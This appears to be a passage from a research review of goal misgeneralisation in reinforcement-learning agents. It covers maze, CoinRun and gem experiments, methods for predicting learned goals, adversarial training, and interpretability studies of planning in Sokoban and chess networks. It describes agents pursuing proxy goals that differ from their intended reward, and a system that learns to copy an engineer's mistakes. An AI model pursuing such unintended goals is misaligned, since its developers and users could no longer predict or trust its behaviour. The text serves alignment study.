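The yellow gem shows that a plausible description of an agent's goal can be far from what the agent has learned. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) noticed that the original test was not quite fair, because the agent saw a shrunken version of the screen in which lines disappeared about half the time but gems only a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this problem and trained over 1,000 agents. In the first set of 100, most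 still preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

When offered a green line instead of a red one, however, many agents chose the line. The way a screen encodes colour probably explains this apparent preference for shape. Yellow consists of red and green light, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. An agent that relies on the green channel sees a green line as its target and may barely detect a red one.

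The researchers checked this by making agents choose between a red and a green line on a black background. Agents that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and the first preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the second. Many agents were therefore looking for a signal in one colour channel, so "prefers colour to shape" was a misleading summary of their behaviour. This does not explain every agent, since one preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, which suggests that it had also learned something about shape.

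These agents were still skilled. A trained agent typically needed 4 steps to reach an object, while a randomly moving one needed 96. The doubt is only about what to call their goal, but it affects predictions of their behaviour. Someone who believed that the agents wanted yellow things would have predicted the wrong choice for many of them when a green line appeared.

The formal definitions do not remove the difficulty. The definition in Langosco and colleagues can identify only goals that the observer has listed, and the team concede that sensible priors are hard to set and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in large environments. Xu and Rivera point out that Orseau and colleagues tried the underlying method only in small gridworlds. The method also assumes that a system has a goal only in the sense that describing it that way works well.

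### Wrong goals that look like lost skill

In the clearest experiments, the agent visibly does something well, but other cases are harder to classify. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) describes an agent whose entire policy is a small decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions about the squares around the agent. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) had reported the same case. In training, the target was always in the top right corner of a grid, with lava in fixed places, and the agent reached the target every time.

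A person can read the tree to see what it does. It keeps an empty square on the agent's left, which amounts to following the wall, and it avoids lava. It contains nothing about finding the target, and the agent got stuck when the target or the lava moved.

Marton calls this goal misgeneralisation, arguing that the agent learned robust skills but followed an unintended objective. By the 2022 definitions, it looks more like capability misgeneralisation. A tree that reacts to nearby squares is a natural example of a device, and an agent that gets stuck is not doing well at any obvious alternative goal. If following the wall counted as its goal, so would almost any habit that stopped working. A new tree that Marton trained with the target and lava in random places solved the task. This shows that such a tree can represent a good policy, but not that the first tree was close to having the skill.

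Image classifiers raise the same problem. One system for detecting skin cancer was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the photograph included a ruler. Shah and colleagues suggest the system can be seen as competent, but with the goal of detecting rulers. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, uses the same example to show how a wrong goal can look like a lack of skill, because the system would fail to detect cancer in more varied photographs. The data fit both descriptions equally well.

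Goal failures and capability failures can also be hard to separate within an agent. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that set themselves intermediate targets and judge whether they can reach them. It accepts the division into goals and capabilities as a sensible way to describe behaviour. But judging a target takes skill, and a misjudgement can make the agent choose a bad one. Reducing false beliefs about which targets are within reach therefore reduces both kinds of failure.

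### How much the examples prove

Hadshar concluded in a 2023 review that the evidence for goal misgeneralisation was weak, even though distribution shift is common. All the examples came from demonstrations, some with very crude differences between training and test, and none had caused harm in the real world. Even the agent that followed the anti-expert, which nobody had designed to fail, ran only in a simulator.

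Hadshar also objects that researchers could observe only what these systems did, and could not show that any of them had learned a goal. The examples therefore establish only "behavioral or functional" goal misgeneralisation. Victoria Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, agreed in an interview for the review, saying of such a system, "Maybe it's just following the wrong heuristic or something." Hadshar interviewed only six researchers, all of whom worked on existential risk from AI, so Krakovna was not inclined to dismiss the problem.

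The objection defeats the claim that CoinRun proves a network has an inner desire to go right. It is weaker against the 2022 papers, whose definitions concern behaviour. Shah and colleagues write that their definition does not require an internal representation of a goal, and Hadshar grants that the distinction may not matter in practice if a sufficiently capable system behaves as though it had the wrong goal. The distinction would still matter for predicting what a system will do, because a system that represents a goal may find new ways to reach it.

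The experiments also provide little evidence of how often the failure occurs. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to display it, and they called for estimates of how many features that stay fixed in training cause problems when they change. Brown and Young have since studied the broader question of how to predict an agent's goals from its training. They compared agents from over 100 training procedures, each in more than 250 new environments. Both 2022 papers found that more varied training made the failure less common.

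### No demonstration of a learned optimiser

None of these experiments shows that a network learned to search for ways to achieve a goal that it represents. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate this, and Shah and colleagues do not assume it. The flight-booking assistant compares options by an objective, but its programmers wrote that procedure, and the assistant learned only the three weights.

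Readers can easily misread "agent" in the gridworld table. A probability of 0.9999 means that assuming a goal predicts the trajectory much better than assuming one of the listed devices. It doesn't show how the system chose its moves, and AlphaGo's move-proposing network would probably pass a similar test without any search.

The experiments only partly support the view that a system need not be an optimiser to be dangerous. They show that researchers can find goal misgeneralisation without establishing that a system uses search, but they do not rule search out. A network that heads for a corner through unfamiliar mazes might be planning a route or following good rules of thumb. Behaviour in these tests cannot determine which, and researchers have since looked inside a maze network to find out.

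## What decides which goal an agent learns

The 2022 experiments show that an agent can learn a wrong goal from a correct reward, but not when this will happen. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not predict whether training will produce the intended goal or a proxy. Later research has made some progress on this question, mostly with agents small enough to train by the hundred.

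### Two conditions, and why they are not enough

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. First, training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills; otherwise, it tends to memorise sequences of actions and fails when something changes. Second, a proxy goal must correlate with the intended goal in training but not later.

These conditions are easy to meet, because almost any real task requires varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. But an agent may still learn the intended goal when both conditions hold, so which goal it learns depends mostly on inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues expect a proxy to win if it is easier to learn, either because it relies on simpler features or because the agent comes across it more often, like the keys in their key-collecting game. They also cite earlier work showing that an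 agent with little experience or computing power often earns more of the true reward if its designers train it on a proxy. A liking for rich food was a similarly useful proxy for our ancestors.

The theory in Elliott and colleagues helps explain why simple policies come first. It describes an idealised learner that spreads its confidence over all possible parameter settings and shifts it as evidence comes in. After n episodes, this learner roughly favours the policy with the smallest value of

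n · G + λ · log n

G is the policy's regret, the average reward it loses compared with the best policy. λ measures the policy's complexity, which is higher if the network's parameters must be set more precisely to produce it. Regret is weighted by n and complexity only by log n, so training favours simple policies at first and policies with lower regret as n grows.

Suppose the coin-seeking policy has a λ 10 higher than the policy of going to the corner. If going to the corner loses an average of 0.1 points per episode, the coin-seeking policy overtakes it after about 650 episodes. If it loses only 0.01 points, because the coin is rarely outside the corner, this takes about 9,100 episodes. If the coin is always in the corner, the coin-seeking policy never overtakes it.

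Real agents do not learn in this idealised way, so the theory offers predictions rather than guarantees. In the team's cheese-finding gridworld, regret fell in sudden steps and estimated complexity rose at each one, as the theory predicts.

### How many counterexamples it takes

In CoinRun, where agents had learned to run to the end of the level and ignore the coin, Langosco and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Agents trained with 2 per cent of such levels missed the coin far less often in the test, and higher percentages helped more. The team counted deaths and stuck agents separately to avoid confusing a loss of skill with a wrong goal. Even agents that had never seen a randomly placed coin in training picked up more coins than an agent unable to see them would have.

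The maze experiment gave a less encouraging result. The cheese had always been in the upper right corner, but the team now let it appear anywhere in a region around that corner and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. Larger regions improved performance in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised the team, because the corner was by then an unreliable guide to where the cheese was.

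The amount of reward an agent loses by following the proxy may explain the difference. A mouse that goes to the corner is still close to cheese two squares away, whereas an agent that runs past a coin loses the whole reward. If so, the amount of reward lost in the counterexamples matters more than their number.

### Agents trained on one goal after another

Brown and Young studied how an agent's whole training history shapes its later choices. Their agents moved through random 8 by 8 mazes, earning 1 point for reaching a goal object and losing 0.1 for each step that did not reach it. The object was a cross, diamond, plus or ring, coloured black, red or blue. They trained 12 agents on a single goal each, one for every combination of shape and colour, then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, which gave another 96. The main analysis covers these 108 agents. A further 190, some of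 which trained alongside an object that earned nothing, brought the total to 298.

In the tests, each maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They used 276 pairs of objects, including some with a colour and shapes that had never marked a goal, and ran each agent for 100 episodes on each pair. The agents had not learned in training what to do in most of these mazes, so they could have behaved erratically.

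To check, Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, as used to rate chess players. The difference between two scores gives the predicted odds that the agent will choose one object over the other, with a difference of 400 corresponding to odds of ten to one. They worked out each agent's scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict its choices in the rest, a method that would have failed if the preferences were circular. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right about which object the agent preferred in 89.73 per cent of cases.

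The agents' preferences were therefore largely coherent, but coherence does not prove that they represented a goal. A network that simply moved towards whatever looked most like a red cross would also rank objects consistently.

Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour, though this depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and cared only weakly about diamonds. Black had the least influence, probably because the maze walls were also black. Brown and Young attribute the importance of shape to the type of network they used, so it is not a general rule about what agents learn.

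Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent formed weaker preferences for new ones. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

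A likely reason is that the agent already went towards red things, so it earned the new reward without having to learn about crosses. The training curves fit this explanation. An agent's reward usually dropped when its goal changed, but it did not drop in some cases where the agent already pursued a feature of the new goal. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". A rat that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a bell that later accompanies the light.

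### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's choices from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden variables, as many as there are colours and shapes in the tests. It trains this miniature agent on the same sequence of goals as the real one:

1. All ten variables start at the same value. Together they determine how much the miniature agent values each colour and shape, and the value v of an object is the sum of the values of its two features.
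2. If the goal is the only object in the maze, the miniature agent reaches it with probability P = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ).
3. The method adjusts the variables in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the objective J = P + τ · h(P), where h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P).
4. If there is a second goal, the method repeats the adjustment for it, starting from the variables that the first stage produced.
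5. For a test maze with two objects, it predicts that the agent will reach each one with a probability proportional to its eᵛ, and neither with a probability proportional to 1.

The first term of J rewards reaching the goal. The second is larger when the outcome is less certain, which stops the miniature agent from becoming perfect, because the real agents are imperfect too. J is highest when the goal's value, v, equals 1/τ. The best fit had τ = 0.698, so training pushes v towards 1.43. At that value, the miniature agent reaches the goal about 81 per cent of the time.

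The method also needs a table of numbers that sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. With τ and the starting value, this makes 57 numbers in total. Brown and Young chose them to make the predictions as close as possible to the real agents' choices, and used the same 57 for all 298 agents.

A simplified example shows how the method reproduces the effects of training order. Suppose that all values start at 0, that training stops when the goal's value reaches 1.5, and that crosses gain value twice as fast as red or diamonds. Training on a red cross then gives 1.0 to crosses and 0.5 to red. If the agent trains on a red diamond first, red and diamonds each gain 0.75. A red cross is then already worth 0.75, so training on it adds only another 0.75. Crosses gain 0.5 of this and red gains 0.25, which brings red to 1.0.

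| Training | Value of red | Value of diamonds | Value of crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Both agents finished training on the red cross, but the one in the second row values crosses half as much as the one in the first. It would even prefer its old goal, because a red diamond is worth 1.75 to it and a red cross 1.5.

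Brown and Young compared the method with several alternatives, using a measure of error that is 0 when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones exactly:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Treat all three outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 |
| Use only the last goal | 0.204 |
| Use both goals but ignore their order | 0.153 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Fit feature values directly to each agent's choices | 0.125 |

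The last row is a lower limit for any method that adds up the values of features. Knowing the earlier goal clearly improves the predictions. The order effects are real but account for little of the overall variation, since knowing the order of the goals hardly improves the predictions.

The method correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71 per cent of cases, again excluding near-ties. This fell to 79.03 per cent when the researchers left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The lower figure is the fairer one to compare with the 89.73 per cent for the Elo scores. Both of the method's figures come from the data used to choose its 57 numbers, but overfitting seems slight, because the error on held-out training histories was only 0.153. The method also worked on more complicated histories than those it was fitted to. When its numbers were chosen using only single-goal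 agents, its error on two-goal agents was 0.185, about half the error from treating all outcomes as equally likely.

This is good evidence that goal generalisation can follow predictable rules, but only in a toy setting. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm, one kind of maze and at most two stages of training. Their method assumes that the value of an object is the sum of the values of its features, which may not be true of more complex goals. Anyone applying it elsewhere would also have to know which features matter and train many agents in order to choose the 57 numbers.

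They also trained each agent with only one random seed, though the seed can greatly affect what an agent learns. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 maze agents to reach a white line, changing only the seed, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. A method that predicts what a training history usually produces would miss such an agent, and so would a developer who trained only a few agents.

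### When training cannot settle the matter

Even a perfect reward cannot rule out a wrong goal if nothing in training distinguishes the two. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a lemma to this effect. Training is ambiguous between the training reward U and another goal U′ if, in every training situation, exactly the same policies are best for both. The lemma covers ambiguous cases where pursuing U′ would do very badly by the standard of U in some other situation. In these cases, a training method that may return any agent that performs optimally in training may return one that pursues U′ in new situations.

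The proof is that an agent that pursues U′ everywhere also performs optimally for U throughout training, so the method may return it. The corner-seeker on the five-by-five grid is an example, as long as the coin never leaves its corner during training.

The lemma shows what may happen but gives no probability. It mainly assumes that training does not favour any agent over others that perform equally well. Real training does favour some, as the regular preferences of Brown and Young's agents show, so developers who understood inductive bias well enough might be able to make it favour the intended goal. But the bias may also favour the proxy, as it did in CoinRun. The lemma also assumes a fixed set of training situations, so it is not an argument against adding new ones that separate the goals.

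Sometimes developers cannot add training examples that separate the intended goal from an unintended one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of a system that learns to judge computer code from a human engineer's labels, but may end up predicting what the engineer would say instead of whether the code works. Only code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice would separate the two, and the engineer cannot label that code correctly. The situation is worse if the engineer makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict. Copying the engineer then earns more reward than being right, so an agent that performs optimally must copy the engineer, which is a case of reward misspecification rather than goal misgeneralisation.

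### Training where the agent does worst

Even when developers can create situations that separate the goals, they have to find those situations and include them in training often enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how often is enough in three maze games. The usual method, domain randomisation, draws training levels at random from a fixed mixture. With this method, agents in two of the games pursued the proxy until about 10 per cent of the levels separated it from the intended goal. In the third, about 1 per cent was enough. These results and the 2 per cent in CoinRun suggest that no single threshold applies everywhere.

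The team proposes minimax regret as an alternative. A second program, the adversary, picks the levels where the agent's regret is greatest, and the agent trains to make that regret as small as possible. If the coin is seldom out of place, the corner-seeker scores almost perfectly in ordinary training, but an adversary would give it only the levels where it misses the coin, and its average score would fall to 0.

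Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that minimising worst-case regret works in the ideal case. If the agent can see which level it is in, the best policy has no regret in any level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of this has a regret of at most ε in every level, so its average return stays within ε of the best possible however the mixture of levels changes after training. Ordinary training has no such guarantee. If the proxy and the intended goal differ in at most a fraction ε of the training levels, and returns range from 0 to 1, an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still come within ε of the best training score.

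In practice, the adversary has to search for bad levels and estimate the regret in each. The team tested two methods. The simpler one stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and reuses them, and the more advanced one also makes small random changes to the stored levels. In the maze where the cheese is usually in the corner, agents trained with every version of both methods learned the intended goal when 1 per cent of the levels distinguished it from the proxy, a far smaller share than ordinary training needed. With exact regret values, the advanced method succeeded in all three games at every share above zero that the team tried, down to one level in 100,000. It could even succeed with no levels that distinguished the two goals at the start, if its changes could create them.

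Exact regret is seldom available, because calculating it requires knowing the best possible return in each level. The practical estimate subtracts the agent's current average return from the best return it has achieved in that level. Suppose a level has three chests, and the agent always opens exactly one because it spends its time collecting keys. Its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 2, so the adversary discards a level that would have exposed the problem. In the game with keys and chests, the advanced method with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

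The guarantee also depends on the reward being correct in the rare levels that the adversary finds. If the reward is wrong there, the adversary may concentrate training on those levels. The Go experiments are another reason for caution, since nine rounds of training against adversaries did not stop a new adversary from beating KataGo. Abdel Sadek and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect more capable AI systems to make better adversaries.

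### Help from a language model or a mentor

Another approach is to use a language model to look for the ambiguity. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) trained an agent in the maze game with the cheese near the upper right corner, and stopped training two thirds of the way through. They showed GPT-4 examples of the agent's routes and asked how the agent might fail elsewhere. In 80 per cent of the queries, GPT-4 identified that the agent could not tell the cheese from its location.

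The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, and asked GPT-4 to choose the better route in each of 1,800 pairs. They trained a reward model on its answers and used this model as the reward for the rest of the agent's training in the original mazes. They did this for ten sizes of the region where the cheese could appear. For seven of the sizes, the agent did better in new mazes than one trained on the ordinary reward, and for the other three it did about as well.

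There was no improvement when the region had size 1. The ambiguity lemma predicts this, because the agent finished its training in mazes where the cheese was always in the corner. Even a reward model that strongly preferred cheese to corners could not reward one without the other.

GPT-4 could supervise the agent without being good at solving mazes. Given 100 routes, half of which reached the cheese, it correctly judged whether 77 of them did, but it solved only 10 per cent of the mazes it was given. This is a small piece of evidence for Beren Millidge's claim that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Success is easy to define in a maze, so the result is weak evidence about supervising harder tasks.

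An agent could also ask for help after training, when it meets something unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun. The mentor was a second agent that had trained with coins in random places, and it chose the move whenever the first agent asked. Help improved the results, even when the agent asked rarely. But an agent that asked when it was unsure which move to make usually asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better. Asking when a program detected unusual images, or unusual activity in the agent's network, worked only about as well as asking at random.

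To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs in the test levels to decide when the agent should ask. The first was given the game screen, and asked 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was in view and never when it was not. The second was given only the agent's internal representation of the screen. It asked more often when the coin was out of view (13.4 per cent) than when it was in view (6.1 per cent), and mainly near ledges, where coins often lay. This suggests that the agent had not learned to represent the coin.

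If so, the agent could reach a coin but could not recognise one, and a wrong goal only partly explains its failure. The experiment in which brief extra training made a CoinRun agent collect more coins fits this explanation, because the agent would have had to learn only what a coin looks like. The explanation also shows why uncertainty was such a poor signal for when to ask for help, since a level with the coin in the wrong place looks normal until the end to an agent that does not represent coins.

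## Do trained networks search, or follow rules of thumb?

Trinh and colleagues had to examine a CoinRun agent's internal representation to find out why it ignored the coin. Settling the dispute over true optimisers requires the same kind of evidence, because a network that searches and one that follows good rules of thumb can make the same moves. Researchers have looked for learned search most thoroughly in networks that play chess and the puzzle game Sokoban. They have also examined the internals of one of the cheese-seeking maze networks that Langosco and colleagues trained.

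### How to test for a plan

A network turns its input into a move through a series of layers, each of which produces numbers called activations. If the network plans ahead, some activations should contain information about its later moves, and that information should influence its current move.

Researchers look for information in a network's activations by training a probe, a small program trained to predict something from them, such as the move after next. The probe might work out the answer itself rather than read it from the activations, so researchers compare it with a probe given only the board, or with one attached to an untrained network. Even a very accurate probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

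Ablation tests whether a network uses particular activations. Researchers set those activations to zero and measure how much worse the network plays. Damage to almost any important part of a network makes it play worse, so a lower score doesn't prove that the damaged part held a plan. Activation patching is more precise. Researchers run the network on two positions that differ in one detail, then copy a single activation from one run into the other. If the network's preferred move changes, that activation carried information about the detail.

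The most demanding test is to write a different plan into the activations and see whether the network carries it out, because random damage would rarely produce the intended behaviour.

### A network that learned to plan

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban from reward alone, without giving it the rules or a planning procedure. The network has three layers with memory and runs them three times for every move. It solved 99 per cent of new levels from the easier set. When the team made it stand still for a few steps at the start, it solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler network with memory did not benefit from the extra time.

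Guez and colleagues judged planning only by behaviour. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) provides some evidence of what the extra thinking time achieves. On some levels the network pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, and six steps of thinking prevented the mistake. But thinking did not help most on the levels where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine the most positions, so if the network was searching, it was searching differently from A*.

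Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied the activations of a network of the same design. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. They trained probes on the activations to predict, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. These probes did far better than ones that saw only the board. Their predictions formed connected routes between boxes and targets when drawn on the board. The routes grew from both ends, and they predicted the agent's later behaviour better after it had stood still for five steps.

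The team then edited the routes in 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long route, and in another 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of the walking levels and 56 to 81 per cent of the box-pushing levels. Random edits of similar size succeeded in at most 34 per cent.

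This is strong evidence that the plans cause the actions. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which a route appeared, ran into a problem and changed.

### How the Sokoban network builds its plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the procedure from the network's weights. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. The team inspected all of them and classed 59 as "path channels", which store planned movements. For example, a high number on a square in a "box right" channel means a box there will go right. Some of these channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times.

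To test this classification, they erased what a channel had carried over from the previous step but let the network recompute it from the current board:

| Channels erased | Fall in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row rules out the explanation that the path channels mattered more only because there were more of them.

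The network builds a plan in four steps, which overlap in time:

1. Filters that detect boxes and targets place a short piece of path next to each.
2. Other filters extend these pieces a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour going straight on over turning.
3. Walls produce negative numbers, which stop a path from growing into them. The filters that extend paths also carry these negative numbers back along a blocked path and so erase it.
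4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

In one large level, a path growing back from the target reached a junction and continued upwards, because that was straight on, until it hit a wall. Negative numbers then spread back to the junction, the upward path faded, and a path in the other direction grew until it met the one coming from the box. When the team forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad path and planned to push the box through the wall. This is better evidence of evaluation than the earlier examples, because the team changed the supposed cause and the pruning stopped.

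They also used their account to repair a failure. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 grids, and on a 40 by 40 level its plans faded after 10 to 15 squares. The team multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the plans by 1.2, and the network solved the level without further training. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but an appendix gives 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4.) The original failure was capability misgeneralisation, but the network's method was general and only its strength was tuned to small grids.

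The network's preferences also differ slightly from its reward. The network loses 0.1 points per step, so a short path earns more reward than a long one, but the path channels do not record length. The network usually picks the shorter path because paths grow at a limited speed and the shorter one connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether length itself mattered by editing the network's memory so that it started with two partly built paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares from completion. It chose the longer one. When the longer path had three squares to go and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. The network uses "quick to complete" as a proxy for "short", and the two differed here only because of the edit. The difference is harmless in this game, but it is the sort of mismatch between a learned objective and a training objective that Hubinger and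 colleagues predicted.

They had also wondered whether training could build a search algorithm in small steps. In this network, the mutual suppression between directions appeared within the first 1 per cent of training and then grew stronger. Four networks trained from other random seeds developed similar mechanisms. The account does not yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, and 21 of the 96 channels have no clear function.

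### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess program based on a neural network, normally combines its network with a programmed search, as KataGo does. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues) studies the network with the search switched off. The network still plays very well on its own. It processes the 64 squares much as a language model processes the words of a sentence, so researchers can examine the activations for each square separately.

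The team selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker one did not, because simple rules were less likely to solve these. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

Patching the destination of the third move, counting each player's turn as one move, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Among squares other than the first move's destination and the square where the two positions differed, the most influential had an average effect of only 0.55. Jenner and colleagues also found a component that passes information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. In some puzzles, zeroing the one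 number that controls this transfer did far more damage than zeroing the component's other 4,095 numbers together. A probe identified the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained network.

These results show that a likely future affects the present choice, but search also requires comparing several futures, which the team did not test. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined this using puzzles in which the network gave each of two good lines a probability of about one half. Damaging the information about the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as one would expect if it compared the lines by where they led. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was hard to detect, and concluded that the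 results cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

The published case against learned search is that pattern matching explains everything, because the network has seen so many games that it recognises patterns several moves long, including the squares that pieces will need later. Search should cope with unfamiliar positions, but pattern matching needs many examples. One critic therefore tested the network on 1,895 problems by chess composers, which look unlike ordinary games and have only one winning move. The network chose that move slightly more than half the time, but it did better on long checkmates than on short ones, which take less calculation. It estimated White's chance of winning at about 40 per cent on the checkmates it solved and 30 per cent on those it missed, whereas a player who had seen a forced checkmate would have been certain of winning.

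A researcher on the look-ahead study replied that the problems may have been so hard that the network often found the first move by luck. The study had tried to exclude such cases by dropping puzzles that the weaker network could solve. But the researcher also thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of the network's strength. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Neither claims that the network always calculates, and the critic's results do not rule out a network that relies mostly on patterns and sometimes looks ahead.

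### Solutions found and then discarded

Look-ahead can also work properly without affecting the final move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined which move the chess network would choose if it stopped after each layer. The paper collected 8,648 puzzles in which stopping at an earlier layer would have given the right move, but the final output was wrong. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

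Probes and ablation showed that look-ahead was still working in these puzzles, so the researchers looked for what overrode it. The right move usually began a sacrifice, but in 68 per cent of cases the network played a quiet move instead. The last layers generally shifted the network towards safe play. When the researchers adjusted a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjustment gained 519 solutions but lost 129.

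Reward misspecification does not explain the failure. The network learns by imitating the results of Leela's programmed search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on these puzzles, the search gave the right move 93 per cent of the weight on average. They suspect that the preference for safety is sensible in most games and carries over to rare positions where a sacrifice wins.

This resembles goal misgeneralisation, because the network can find the win but instead follows a preference that usually goes with winning. "Play safe" may not be a goal, since it could be just a tendency of the last few layers. Either way, researchers who had found only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move.

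### What steers the maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always in a 5 by 5 region at the top right. In about 5,000 test mazes where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner diverged, the network reached the cheese 71 per cent of the time. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues used three distances to predict whether it would reach the cheese, with 82 per cent accuracy.

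One of these was the straight-line distance to the cheese from the point where the routes parted. It mattered even when the researchers controlled for the number of steps. A planner looking for the shortest route would use only the number of steps, because the mouse cannot walk through walls. The result suggests that the mouse is drawn to cheese partly because it is close on the screen.

The team found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network track the location of the cheese. When they set one of the 32,768 activations at that stage to a high value, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went towards the part of the maze that the activation represented. The edit worked better for places near the usual route to the corner than for places far from it. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so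 other parts of the network must also track its location.

The researchers could also change how strongly the cheese and the corner attracted the mouse. They recorded how the network's activations changed when a maze contained cheese, then subtracted that difference from the activations. The mouse then largely ignored the cheese, but adding the difference did not make it seek cheese more often. Adding a similar difference for the corner drew the mouse there, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Several cues affect where the mouse goes, and which has the most influence depends on the maze, so the network does not seem to store one goal in one place.

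Mini and colleagues' work shows what attracts a misgeneralising agent, but it does not establish how the network turns a location into a route. The network may compare routes, which would be search, or it may have learned rules for getting round walls.

### Does any of them meet the strict definition?

An optimiser in the strict sense compares options and represents the objective it uses to judge them. The clearest proof that a network represents an objective would be to swap that objective for another.

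| Network | Does it represent an objective? | Does it compare options? | Have these researchers swapped the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Partly: it marks targets and gives paths different strengths | Yes, rival paths | No, only the route |
| Chess | It estimates the chance of winning, but may not choose moves by it | Probably, in some positions | No, only the style of play |
| Maze | It represents where the cheese is | Unknown | Partly: the location, and the balance between cheese and corner |

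Taufeeque and colleagues say that their network is a learned optimiser, and the case for this is the strongest of the three. The network keeps rival paths in memory, drops those that fail and acts on the one that remains. It is less clear that it has an objective, because no known part of it scores a complete plan. A path wins because of how the filters strengthen it as it grows, and the aim of getting boxes onto targets may exist only in the filters that start paths at the targets. Someone who requires an objective that researchers can locate and replace would say that the network searches but does not fully meet the definition of a learned optimiser.

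Researchers could help settle this by writing a false target into the channels that mark targets and seeing whether the network plans a complete route to it. A harder test would be to use the same planner for a different goal, such as keeping boxes away from targets. If a small edit achieved that, the goal would be separate from the search, as the strict definition suggests.

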